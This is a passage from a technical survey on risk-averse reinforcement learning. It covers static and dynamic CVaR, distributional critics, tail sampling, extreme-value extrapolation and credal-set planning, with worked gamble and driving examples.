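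A designer who wants to rule out the catastrophe can instead put a hard limit on its probability and maximise the average among the policies that respect the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per run, the agent must decline the gamble whatever it pays, and has no reason to accept a certain loss of 999 when it can decline. If the limit is 1 in 100, the agent may take the gamble, and does so for any payment above about 1. Once the probability is below the limit, the limit gives the agent no reason to reduce it further. The limit also depends only on whether the catastrophe happens, so the designer has to decide in advance which outcomes count as catastrophes. CVaR doesn't require that decision, but it lets the agent trade a catastrophe against ordinary gains.

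### Judging the whole run

So far the agent has made a single decision. In a longer run, a designer can apply CVaR in two ways. Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total return of the run. Dynamic CVaR, sometimes called nested or iterated CVaR, applies it again at every step.

Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of runs, so the length of a run changes what the agent will accept. Suppose a run is 1,000 rounds of the original gamble without discounting. The worst tenth of runs contain about three losses on average, and their average return is about 1,950. An agent that refuses a single round at this α therefore prefers playing all 1,000 to playing none, although the chance of at least one loss is 63 percent. This may be acceptable to the bookmaker, but not to a hospital where each loss stands for a death. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample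 Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, likewise warn that static CVaR can let an agent enter catastrophic states as long as the risk to its total reward remains acceptable.

Static CVaR can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. The agent's first move leads to a payoff of 2 with probability 0.9, and otherwise to state B. At B, the agent can choose a safe action that yields 0, or a risky action that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

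When CVaR is computed at the start, the worst tenth of runs are the ones that reach B. Those runs have an average return of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if the agent plans to take the risky action there, and 0 if it plans to take the safe action, so the risky plan is better. But if the agent recomputes CVaR after reaching B, the risky action's worst tenth of outcomes is now the payoff of −2, so the agent switches to the safe action.

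Both calculations are correct. The payoff of −2 has a probability of 1 in 100 from the start and 1 in 10 from B. Researchers call this time inconsistency. It rules out the usual method of finding the best action for each late state and working backwards, because the best action at B depends on how the agent got there and on what could have happened instead.

### Remembering the reward so far

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (average value at risk is another name for CVaR), solved this problem with the optimisation form. Once the target η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, E[(η − Z)₊]. Ordinary methods can do this if the agent knows how much more reward it needs to reach the target, so Bäuerle and Ott add this remaining target to the state. After a reward r, the remaining target changes from η to (η − r)/γ,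 where dividing by γ accounts for discounting. An outer search then finds the best starting target.

In Gagne and Dayan's example, the best starting target is 1. The agent has collected nothing when it reaches B, so the remaining target is still 1. The risky action falls short by 3 with probability 0.1, so its average shortfall is 0.3. The safe action always falls short by 1, so the agent takes the risky action, as planned. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that this works because static CVaR concerns the distribution of returns as seen from the start, and the agent can use the running total to work out how its present choice will affect that distribution.

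The repair holds the agent to its original plan, even though a fresh calculation at B would still favour the safe action. Whether the agent should keep to the plan depends on whose risk matters. A hospital that judges a treatment rule by outcomes for the worst-off tenth of all its patients has a reason to follow the plan, but a patient already in state B may reasonably prefer the fresh calculation.

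Adding a running total also makes learning harder. In the version of Bäuerle and Ott, the agent receives no reward until the run ends, when it pays for any shortfall. An agent that learns by trial and error then has little to show which of its earlier actions mattered. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread this signal over the run. At each step, their agent receives the amount by which the latest reward reduces the shortfall:

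(η)₊ − (η − r)₊

A reward of 4 counts in full if the remaining target is 10, but only as 3 if the remaining target is 3. Once the agent has passed the target, further gains count for nothing, but a loss that takes it back below the target counts against it. The optimal policy stays the same. Muni and colleagues also proved that their method converges from any bounded starting guess, whereas the older update can settle on a value of zero everywhere, which teaches the agent nothing. One training run gives policies for all levels of α. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also keeps a running total, but learns the whole distribution of the return, and proves that the resulting policy's CVaR is close to the best possible.

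Chow and colleagues proposed a different repair that turned out to be wrong. They added the current risk level to the state instead of the running total of reward. In the example, the level would rise from 0.1 at the start to 1 at B, where every outcome belongs to the original worst tenth. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to divide into a grid than a running total, and many later papers adopted the method. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can return a suboptimal policy however fine the grid.

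In the dual form, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary decides how to divide the budget. The algorithm of Chow and colleagues in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing the division, so it can overstate the CVaR that any real policy achieves. Godbout and Durand traced the failures to this overestimate. They also found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting level, so a better algorithm could not fix the approach. This matters for safety-critical systems because the computed value can make a policy look safer than it is. The result of Chow and colleagues about robustness to model errors does not rely on this algorithm and remains valid.

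### Judging every step

Dynamic CVaR avoids time inconsistency by building the measure into each step. Let V(s′) be the value of the next state s′. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ CVaR_α(V(s′))

This is the standard equation of reinforcement learning with CVaR in place of the average. An algorithm can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The best policy depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to keep a running total. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent chooses the safe action at B, as it planned from the start.

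Dynamic CVaR is harder to interpret than static CVaR. Rigter gives an example with two fair coin flips and four equally likely endings, the two worst of which have returns of −4 and −2. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR is the average of those two returns, −3. The dynamic CVaR takes the worse half of the outcomes at each flip, which leaves only the ending with a return of −4, even though its probability is one quarter.

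The effect grows with the length of the run. For 1,000 rounds of the gamble at α = 0.1, the dynamic CVaR is 1,000 × (−5.05) = −5,050, and the agent declines. That is the return of a run with ten losses, and only about one run in nine million has ten or more, a far more extreme case than α = 0.1 suggests. Static CVaR gives the adversary one tenfold budget for the whole run, whereas dynamic CVaR gives it a new tenfold budget every round. Rigter and colleagues similarly describe dynamic risk as the average return when an adversary changes the transition probabilities at each step.

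This can make an agent far too cautious. In a second example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent with dynamic CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5. Muni and colleagues cite this excessive caution, and the difficulty of interpreting dynamic CVaR, as reasons to prefer static CVaR. But the same property can help against a repeated catastrophe. An agent with dynamic CVaR refuses the 1,000 rounds because wins in later rounds never dilute the loss in the current one. The possible win within a single round still dilutes the loss, so the agent accepts all 1,000 rounds when the payment is 12.

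### The data that dynamic CVaR needs

Every form of CVaR needs more data than an average does. At α = 0.1, only about one sample in ten falls in the tail, so collecting a given number of tail samples takes about ten times that many samples in total. For static CVaR, this reasoning gives the correct scaling, an extra factor of 1/α in the number of samples. Dynamic CVaR is more complicated, because errors in the tail carry over from one step to the next.

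Deng and colleagues studied how many samples an agent needs when it can draw next states from a simulator for any state and action. Their algorithm estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, then solves the equation for dynamic CVaR. The table gives the number of samples the algorithm needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in every state, and the minimum any algorithm needs in the hardest problems. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and p_min the smallest nonzero transition probability. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

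| Risk level | Samples that are enough | Samples needed in the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any α | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ α² ε²) | (1 − γα) SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ α ε²) |
| α at least γ | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) |
| α at most p_min | SA / p_min | SA / p_min |

When α is at least γ, the cost is the same as for an agent that maximises its average return. This helps little in practice, because if γ is 0.99, α must also be at least 0.99, which makes the agent hardly cautious at all.

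For smaller α, the two bounds depend in the same way on the number of states and actions and on the discount factor, but differently on α. With γ at 0.99, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the upper bound by 100 and the lower bound by about 11. The number of samples needed lies between the two bounds. The upper bound grows as 1/α² because a step in its proof limits the error in CVaR to 1/α times the error in an average. The error in an average falls as 1/√n, so offsetting the factor of 1/α takes 1/α² times as many samples.

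These figures assume a simulator that the agent can query at will. Deng and colleagues list earlier bounds for agents that have to reach each state by acting. Those bounds grow exponentially with the length of the run, because the states that matter most may lie at the end of a chain of unlikely events. An offline agent can't request samples, so the simulator bound doesn't guarantee an accurate CVaR for actions that its dataset barely covers.

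In the last row of the table, only the worst possible outcome matters, so the agent needs to know which outcomes can happen but not how often. An α of 0.001 is such a case in the gamble. About 4,600 trials give a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one loss, and an agent that judges each action by its worst recorded outcome declines the gamble once it has seen a loss.

At α = 0.1, the agent also needs a good estimate of the loss rate. Any error in that rate is multiplied by 10,050 in the CVaR, compared with 1,005 in the mean. After 1,000 trials, the typical error in the CVaR is about 10, twice the distance between the true CVaR of −5.05 and 0, so the agent may well accept. After 100,000 trials, the typical error is about 1, and the agent will almost certainly decline.

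## Learning the return distribution and its tail

To compare actions by CVaR, an agent needs the probability of each possible return. Most reinforcement learning agents learn only the average return of each action, so they can't distinguish the one-in-a-thousand gamble from a certain payoff of 3.995. Distributional reinforcement learning agents instead learn the whole probability distribution of the return.

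### Passing distributions backwards

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, gave the approach its modern form. Let Z(s,a) be the random return that follows action a in state s. It satisfies

Z(s,a) = r + γZ(s′,a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. To update its estimate, the agent takes the distribution it has stored for the next state and action, multiplies every possible return by γ, and adds the reward. Over many updates it blends the results for all the next states that can occur.

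Suppose a step gives a reward of −1 and leads to the gamble, and γ is 0.9. The payoffs of 5 and −1,000 become returns of 3.5 and −901, and their probabilities stay at 0.999 and 0.001. An agent that learns averages would pass back only their mean, 2.6.

For a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to the true distribution. If the agent also improves its policy as it learns, the averages still converge, but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions that each have an average return of 0. One always gives 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Depending on how the agent breaks ties, its learned distribution can alternate forever between the two actions' distributions. This doesn't matter to an agent that maximises the average, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 would keep switching between 0 and −1.

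### Bins and quantiles

A program cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so it must approximate one. C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, uses a categorical representation, in which a neural network learns the probability of each of 51 evenly spaced return values, or bins. When an updated return falls between two bins, the algorithm splits its probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. It moves any return outside the range to the nearest end.

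The designer has to choose the range in advance, and a bad choice can hide a catastrophe. If the bins run from −100 to 100, the algorithm records the gamble's loss of 1,000 as a loss of 100. The agent then computes a CVaR of 2.96 at α = 0.1 and accepts the gamble, even if it knows the odds exactly. If the bins run from −1,000 to 1,000, the agent declines, but it computes a CVaR of −10 instead of the true −5.05 because the bins are now 40 apart.

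*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) fixes the probabilities and learns the return values. Its critic, the network that estimates returns, outputs N values, each with probability 1/N. With ten values, the lowest estimates the 5 percent quantile, which is the return that only 5 percent of outcomes fall below. The next estimates the 15 percent quantile, and so on up to 95 percent. To learn the 5 percent quantile, training uses a loss of 0.95 for each unit the estimate is above an observed return and 0.05 for each unit it is below. The average loss is smallest when 5 percent of returns fall below the estimate.

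Quantiles need no preset range, but they can miss a rare event. All ten quantiles of the gamble equal 5, because the lowest is at the 5 percent level and the loss has a probability of 0.1 percent. More data would not help, because the critic needs at least 500 quantiles for the lowest one to reach the loss.

The omission carries over from step to step. Suppose the agent plays 1,000 rounds without discounting. In the last round, all ten quantiles of the remaining return are 5. One round earlier they are all 10, and at the start they are all 5,000. The true average return from the start is 3,995, because most runs contain at least one loss.

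Some newer critics take the probability level as an input and can estimate any quantile. *RAMAC* (2025), an offline method, uses such a critic because CVaR requires the entire distribution. An agent that samples levels at random can still miss rare events. At α = 0.1, only 1 percent of the levels in the tail correspond to the gamble's loss, so an average over 32 random tail levels misses it 72 percent of the time.

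### Choosing an action by its tail

Suppose a critic with ten quantiles has learned these returns for two routes.

| Level | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −20 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Long route | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two lowest values, which is −9 for the short route and 3.5 for the long one, so the agent takes the long route. At α = 0.25, the third-lowest value counts half as much as each of the two lowest, and CVaR is −6 for the short route and 3.6 for the long one. The average of all ten values is 6.5 for the short route and 5 for the long one, so an agent that maximises the mean takes the short route.

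Whether an agent that learns a return distribution is cautious depends on how it uses the distribution. C51 and the quantile algorithm of Dabney and colleagues both choose the action with the highest mean, so learning the distribution doesn't make them cautious. They became popular because they scored well on Atari video games, where the best quantile version had a median score a third higher than C51's. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains one critic to predict the distribution of safety costs for a walking robot, and compares a version that uses the mean with one that uses the high-cost tail.

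Applying CVaR only when the agent selects an action is not enough either, because the learned distribution depends on what the agent will do later. Suppose action X returns a certain 2. Action Y leads to a choice between a certain 4 and a bet that returns 9 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. The bet has the higher mean, 5.1, so a critic trained to maximise the mean evaluates Y as if the agent will take the bet. At α = 0.1, Y then has a CVaR of −30, so the agent chooses X, even though Y followed by the certain 4 would always return more.

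The next action a′ in the update must therefore come from a cautious rule too. With static CVaR, that rule must also depend on the running total of reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* tries starting totals spaced ε apart, which brings the policy's CVaR within 4ε of the best possible. With dynamic CVaR, the agent passes back a single number instead of a distribution.

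### A distribution without a sample size

After ten wins in a row, the learned distribution of the gamble puts all its probability on 5, exactly as it would after ten million. Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z describes the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. Dabney and colleagues likewise note that the distribution does not describe uncertainty in the estimate.

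In unfamiliar states, a network's quantiles depend on how it happens to generalise, so their spread mixes randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) with ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Clements and colleagues separate these by training a second network on the same targets. Half the average squared gap between the networks' matching quantiles estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the covariance between the two sets of quantiles estimates the aleatoric. For example, if one network predicts quantiles of 1 and 3 and the other predicts 3 and 5, the epistemic estimate is 2 and the aleatoric estimate is 1. In the cliff test, an agent that used both networks found the safe route sooner, and fell less often during training, than one that penalised the spread of a single network's quantiles.

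Not all current methods include this check. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains an ensemble of critics for reward but only one quantile critic for safety costs. Using the reward critics' noisy training method for costs as well made the cost quantiles unstable, which led to inaccurate CVaR estimates and broken safety limits. A single critic was steadier, but it can't be used to measure disagreement about the costs.

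### Few samples reach the tail

An agent can also improve its CVaR directly from whole runs, without a critic. It collects N runs, keeps the αN with the worst returns, and adjusts its policy to improve those returns. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that α is often between 0.01 and 0.05, which means the agent discards 95 to 99 percent of its data.

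For example, a batch of 400 plays of the gamble can be used to estimate CVaR at α = 0.05. Only the worst 20 plays count. With probability 0.67 the batch contains no loss, and the estimate is 5. If it contains one loss, the estimate is about −45. The average estimate over many batches is the true value, −15.1, but no single batch gives an estimate close to that.

Discarding good runs can also stop learning completely. Greenberg and colleagues built a maze in which reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1. The short path passes a spot where, in 20 percent of runs, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The long path has the best CVaR. Early in training, about 90 percent of runs reached neither the guard nor the target and had the same low return. The worst 5 percent therefore all had the same return, so the agent could not learn which actions were better.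 It never trained on the occasional run that took the long path to the target, a problem they call blindness to success. They prove that, in an example with a batch size of 400, α = 0.05 and 25 percent of returns tied for worst, the chance of escaping this blindness within a million training steps is below one in ten million.

Their algorithm starts with α = 1 and lowers it gradually, so the agent sees successful runs first. It also generates difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur and corrects for this in the calculation. If an agent could sample only from the tail, the variance of its updates would fall by at least a factor of 1/α, which would make up for the discarded data. However, the designer must be able to control the conditions, for example by making the guard appear more often in a simulator, and the agent can't learn about a danger that the simulator leaves out.

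### The Gaussian shortcut

Some critics assume that returns follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, and learn only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) chose this shape because it gives CVaR by a simple formula, which the algorithm needs at every update. At α = 0.1, the formula is

CVaR₀.₁ = μ − 1.755σ

This is the same as a fixed penalty on noise, so it has the same flaw as MOPO's penalty. It gives the free lottery ticket a CVaR of about −55, although the true CVaR is 0.

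A Gaussian also has only one peak, so it can't represent failures as a separate peak. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* argues that thin tails do little harm in its driving tasks because a collision has a fixed maximum penalty. The gamble's loss also has a fixed maximum, but at α = 0.001 a Gaussian gives the gamble a CVaR of about −103 instead of −1,000.

Researchers continue to use this kind of critic, at least as a baseline. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested one on four simulated robots, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. It met the limit in every training run on two robots. A newer method, OQ-SAC, met it in every training run on three robots and in four of five on the fourth. The two methods differ in more than the shape of the distribution, so this doesn't prove that the Gaussian approximation caused the difference in results. *BCPPO* (2026),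 which also uses a Gaussian approximation, acknowledges that the approximation can miss multiple peaks and heavy tails.

### Sampling where the tail is uncertain

Three methods from autumn 2026 are meant to improve tail estimates from limited data. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimates the CVaR of a fixed policy in a simulator that can restart from any state. The method selects which state-action pairs to sample most instead of simulating complete runs.

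The method begins with a small pilot that samples every pair equally and yields a rough model with categorical return distributions. For each pair, it calculates how much one new sample would shift the estimated CVaR, adding up the effects at every stage where the pair recurs. It then allocates most of the remaining samples in proportion to the standard deviation of that shift. For example, a pair with a standard deviation of 3 gets three times as many of these samples as a pair with a standard deviation of 1. The method splits the small remainder equally among all pairs, in case the pilot was misleading.

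On a slippery grid beside a cliff, with α = 0.1, the method's mean squared error was 76 percent lower than with complete runs for the same amount of sampling, and 41 percent lower than when it sampled pairs in proportion to how often the policy visits them. Bourigault and colleagues also tested language models that answer a question and then review their answer several times. With six model calls per question, the basic method had a larger error than equal sampling for two of the six models because the pilot had missed rare outcomes. A second version averages the tail-based and visit-based shares. Its error was 6 to 9 percent of that of equal sampling.

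For the rarest catastrophes, however, targeting the tail adds nothing. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if a return X falls below its maximum x* with a probability smaller than α, then

CVaR_α(X) = (E[X] − (1 − α)x*) / α

For the gamble at α = 0.1, this gives (3.995 − 0.9 × 5) / 0.1 = −5.05, as before. CVaR then depends only on the mean, so the best samples for estimating the mean are also the best for estimating CVaR. This is consistent with experiments on a review task with financial questions, where failures were rare and a version that targeted the mean had a lower error in 15 of 16 settings.

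The method assigns zero probability to any outcome it has not sampled. A pilot of 100 plays has a 90 percent chance of missing the gamble's loss. When that happens, every sampled payoff is 5, so the calculated influence is zero and the gamble gets few further samples. Sampling by visits helps only if the policy visits the dangerous state often. The theory also assumes a fixed list of possible outcomes, and its guarantee does not hold uniformly as events become rarer.

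### Extrapolating beyond the data

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, estimate the far tail from losses that are large but less extreme. They rely on a result from extreme value theory, which says that for many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This curve has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If L is the loss, the average over the worst fraction α is

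CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(L > u)/α

Suppose 5 percent of losses exceed a threshold of 20, with σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2. At α = 0.001, s is 50 and the estimated CVaR is a loss of about 63. With 100,000 samples, a direct estimate would use only the worst 100, while this estimate uses the 5,000 above the threshold. The algorithm tests thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles, and uses the direct estimate if the curve doesn't fit the losses above any of them.

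They tested the idea on a seller of share options who trades the underlying share each day to limit losses. The share price occasionally jumps. They trained two neural networks at α = 0.001, one with the extrapolated CVaR and one with the direct estimate. On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the networks performed almost identically, both with an average loss of −1.31 (a gain). On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1 percent of option payoffs, extrapolation cut the average loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest loss from 114.27 to 84.36.

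The second test selects paths by the size of the option payoff, not the seller's loss. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that it does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. During training, the two networks also reached similar CVaRs on separate validation paths after about 20 passes through the data. The benefit appears in extreme markets, but there is little sign of it in CVaR, the measure both networks were trained to improve.

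Extrapolation assumes that unseen losses continue the pattern of the large losses already seen. This is reasonable for floods or price movements, where moderate events resemble extreme ones. But if the gamble's ordinary payoffs varied between 4 and 6, extrapolating from a thousand trials without a loss would give a worst return of about 3 or 4, when the actual worst is −1,000. The option test does not cover this case, because its training data included price jumps. Even the smallest training set, of 50,000 paths, would contain about 1,200 paths with a jump.

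### Searching a tree of possible futures

An agent with a simulator can also plan before it acts. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the branches that look best. Standard versions store only a summary value for each action, usually an average. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two algorithms that store a distribution of returns instead. CATSO counts returns in bins, while PATSO keeps the returns themselves and merges the closest pair when memory is full.

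Before each simulated choice, both algorithms draw a random distribution for each action, consistent with that action's counts, and compute its CVaR. An action with few trials gets more variable CVaR estimates and a larger exploration bonus. The algorithms pass a single CVaR-based value back up the tree, so they optimise dynamic CVaR. The final recommendation uses only the recorded distribution and does not adjust for small counts.

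The table gives the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs, over 50 repetitions. UCT is the standard search based on averages.

| Task and catastrophe | α | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt: failed attempt | 0.25 | 119.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving: severe delay or crash cost | 0.05 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 0 |
| Grid shortcut: fall from a cliff | 0.05 | 8.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting: bankruptcy | 0.25 | 21.12 | 2.02 | 8.46 |
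| Maze: severe penalty from a guard | 0.25 | 61.70 | 1.32 | 0 |

PATSO had fewer catastrophes than UCT on every task, and CATSO had fewer on every task except driving. Caution can greatly reduce the average return, however. In the treasure hunt, both new algorithms chose a certain return of 2 over a risky option that returns 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, an average of 194. Most of the catastrophes were also not rare. The least frequent, in the driving task, happened in more than 1 percent of UCT's runs, and each search used at least 10,000 simulations. The results show that the algorithms avoid dangers that appear many times in the search, but not that they can handle a danger too rare to appear in it.

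PATSO gives no probability to returns that its simulations have never produced. CATSO starts with one imaginary observation in every bin, so an unseen return within its range keeps a small probability, which shrinks as real observations accumulate. In the experiments, however, the range started with almost no width and expanded only to include returns that had occurred, so a return worse than any so far had no bin. Trinh and colleagues leave learned simulators to future work. If the simulator is a world model that gives the gamble's loss zero probability, the loss will never appear in a simulated future, however many are run.

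## Which dangers each approach misses

Löhr and colleagues tested cautious agents on a driving task in which one stretch of road causes crashes at random. They controlled how much data the agent had about that stretch, which is mostly unfamiliar after a few observations and a known random danger after many. They could therefore use the same road to test where uncertainty penalties and risk-sensitive objectives each fail.

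### A short road and a safe detour

A car must reach a goal on a grid with 64 open cells. The short road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1 when the car enters it. The car therefore crashes in about 27 percent of drives on this road (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). The detour takes 26 steps and has no hazards.

Each step costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 40. A crash costs 8 instead of the usual 1 and ends the drive. The detour therefore always returns 14, and a successful drive on the short road returns 32. Löhr and colleagues give the short road's mean reward as 20.4, which implies that the hazard cells come at the third, fourth and fifth steps. A crash there gives a return of −10, −11 or −12:

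mean = 0.1 × (−10) + 0.09 × (−11) + 0.081 × (−12) + 0.729 × 32 = 20.4

On average, the short road beats the detour by about 6. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is much worse, because every drive in the worst tenth is a crash:

CVaR₀.₁ = (0.081 × (−12) + 0.019 × (−11)) / 0.1 = −11.8

The detour's CVaR is 14, the same as its mean. An agent that knows the odds should therefore take the short road if it maximises the average and the detour if it maximises CVaR.

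The agents plan offline from a dataset that holds 1,000 crash-free observations of every ordinary cell and k observations of every hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. For each value of k, Löhr and colleagues drew 150 random datasets, had every agent plan a route from each one, and drove each route 1,000 times.

### Three agents on the same data

One agent estimates each cell's crash probability as the recorded share of crashes and maximises its mean reward. Averaged over all values of k, it crashed in 27 percent of drives and earned 19.1. More data did not make it safer, because the short road is better on average. With little data it earned less than 20.4 because it avoided cells that happened to have a crash on record, sometimes by taking a longer path through a fourth hazard cell.

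The next agent uses the same estimates but maximises CVaR at α = 0.1. Once the data show the danger, it takes the detour. Until a crash is recorded, it estimates the crash probability at zero, so the short road seems to return a certain 32. A column of three hazard cells shows no crash with probability 0.9^(3k), which is 73 percent at k = 1, 28 percent at k = 4 and 8 percent at k = 8. The hazard is two cells wide, so the chance that at least one column has no recorded crash is higher, at 93, 49 and 15 percent. In the experiment, this agent drove into the hazard when observations were few and stopped as crashes appeared in the data.

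The last agent also maximises CVaR, but for each cell it considers a range of crash probabilities that fit the data reasonably well, called the credal set, and it chooses the route that does best under the least favourable ones. After one crash-free observation of a hazard cell, the credal set extends up to a crash probability of 0.85. This upper limit falls to 0.21 after eight crash-free observations and 0.09 after twenty. The agent did not crash at any k. It differs from the previous agent only in using the credal set, so the credal set accounts for the difference in crashes.

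### The agent missing from the comparison

The experiment has no agent that guards only against ignorance. Such an agent would maximise its mean reward under the least favourable crash probabilities in the same ranges. Löhr and colleagues describe this rule as the α = 1 case of their own. Like an uncertainty penalty, the rule becomes less cautious as data accumulate.

The figures in the rest of this subsection are new calculations from the published parameters, not results that Löhr and colleagues report. Löhr and colleagues set the plausibility level β at 0.15, so a crash probability stays in the range if it makes the data at least 15 percent as likely as the best-fitting probability does. Ordinary cells also have a small range, with an upper limit of about 0.0019 per cell after 1,000 crash-free observations. Over the detour's 25 cells, that limit gives a 4.6 percent chance of a crash, which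 lowers the detour's worst-case mean from 14 to 12.4.

If no crashes have been recorded in the hazard cells, the short road's worst-case mean is 11.7 after nine observations per cell and 13.2 after ten. The agent therefore switches to the short road after ten observations per cell.

If the data instead match the true crash rate, the agent stays cautious for longer.

| Observations per hazard cell | Crashes on record per cell | Highest plausible crash probability | Worst-case mean on the short road | Route |
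|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.37 | −0.1 | Detour |
| 20 | 2 | 0.28 | 5.3 | Detour |
| 50 | 5 | 0.20 | 10.8 | Detour |
| 100 | 10 | 0.17 | 13.6 | Short road |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.12 | 18.2 | Short road |

The agent stops taking the detour at about 73 observations per cell. From then on it crashes in 27 percent of drives, and further data only reinforce its choice. The published experiment omits this agent and stops at 50 observations per cell. With typical data, the agent would still have taken the detour at that point, so it would have looked as safe as the agent that combines CVaR with a credal set.

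If the data contained no crashes, the combined agent would need about 77 observations per cell, instead of 10, before it took the short road. At the true crash rate, it never takes the short road, because that road's CVaR settles at −11.8.

### How far the combined agent's safety extends

The probability of a crash on the short road is 27 percent, which exceeds α = 0.1, so the worst tenth of drives are all crashes, with no successful drives to offset them. If each hazard cell caused a crash less than about 1.4 percent of the time, or 4 percent over the whole road, an agent that knew the odds and maximised CVaR at the same α would take the short road. The credal set would not prevent this, because with enough data its range of crash rates narrows to the true rate.

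Löhr and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger map, where each hazard cell causes a crash 1.2 percent of the time. The direct route crosses twelve of these cells, so its total crash rate is 13.5 percent, still above α. The combined agent again never crashed. The agent that relied on estimated odds took the direct route at every k up to 67, still crossed the hazard in 73 percent of datasets at k = 90, and became safe only at k = 167.

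It probably improves slowly because a planner with many paths to choose from tends to find one that looks safe by luck. At k = 67, a given straight line of twelve hazard cells has no recorded crashes in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets. But about 45 percent of individual cells have none, and on this map the car can move diagonally to steer between the others. A large map therefore needs more data than one would estimate from a single path.

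Löhr and colleagues also point out that the combined agent prefers the safe detour only if the detour's cells are well sampled. Their parameters imply a minimum of about 600 observations per ordinary cell. With fewer, the detour's 25 slightly uncertain cells look worse in the tail than three hazard cells, partly because a crash late in a long drive adds to the many step costs already incurred. The agent would then choose the road on which it crashes 27 percent of the time.

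Finally, the agent's designers specify from the start that crashes can happen and how bad they are, so only their probability is unknown. The agent can therefore avoid a crash that nobody has recorded, but it could not do the same for a kind of accident that its designers left off the list of outcomes.

### Collisions that disagreement does not locate

On the grid, the hazard cells are the least observed. Elsewhere, dangerous states can be well observed and safe ones rarely observed. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested whether disagreement between models helps a robot avoid collisions.

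The simulated robot crosses a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances in 32 directions with a laser sensor (lidar), but it does not observe how the obstacles will move. At each step, a planner samples 50 sequences of ten actions and predicts the result of each one with a learned model. The robot then takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost:

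cost = predicted final distance to the goal + λ × risk signal

The full formula also has a small charge for large movements. Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and compared four risk signals:

- Disagreement is the spread between the predictions of an ensemble of three models. For models that consist of a single network, Wang approximated it by randomly switching off parts of the network.
- The collision predictor is a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded states and actions, each with a label for whether a collision followed.
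- Time to collision is the predicted number of steps until an obstacle comes within 0.4 metres.
- Minimum distance is the smallest gap between the planned path and any obstacle, with the obstacles held at their currently observed positions.

The table gives the percentage of 200 runs that ended in a collision. Each setting used the same 200 combinations of start, goal and obstacles.

| Weight λ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Minimum distance |
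|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Wang also measured how well three of the signals separate dangerous states from safe ones, using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen collision state gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe state, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Disagreement scored 0.60, the collision predictor 0.97 and minimum distance 1.00.

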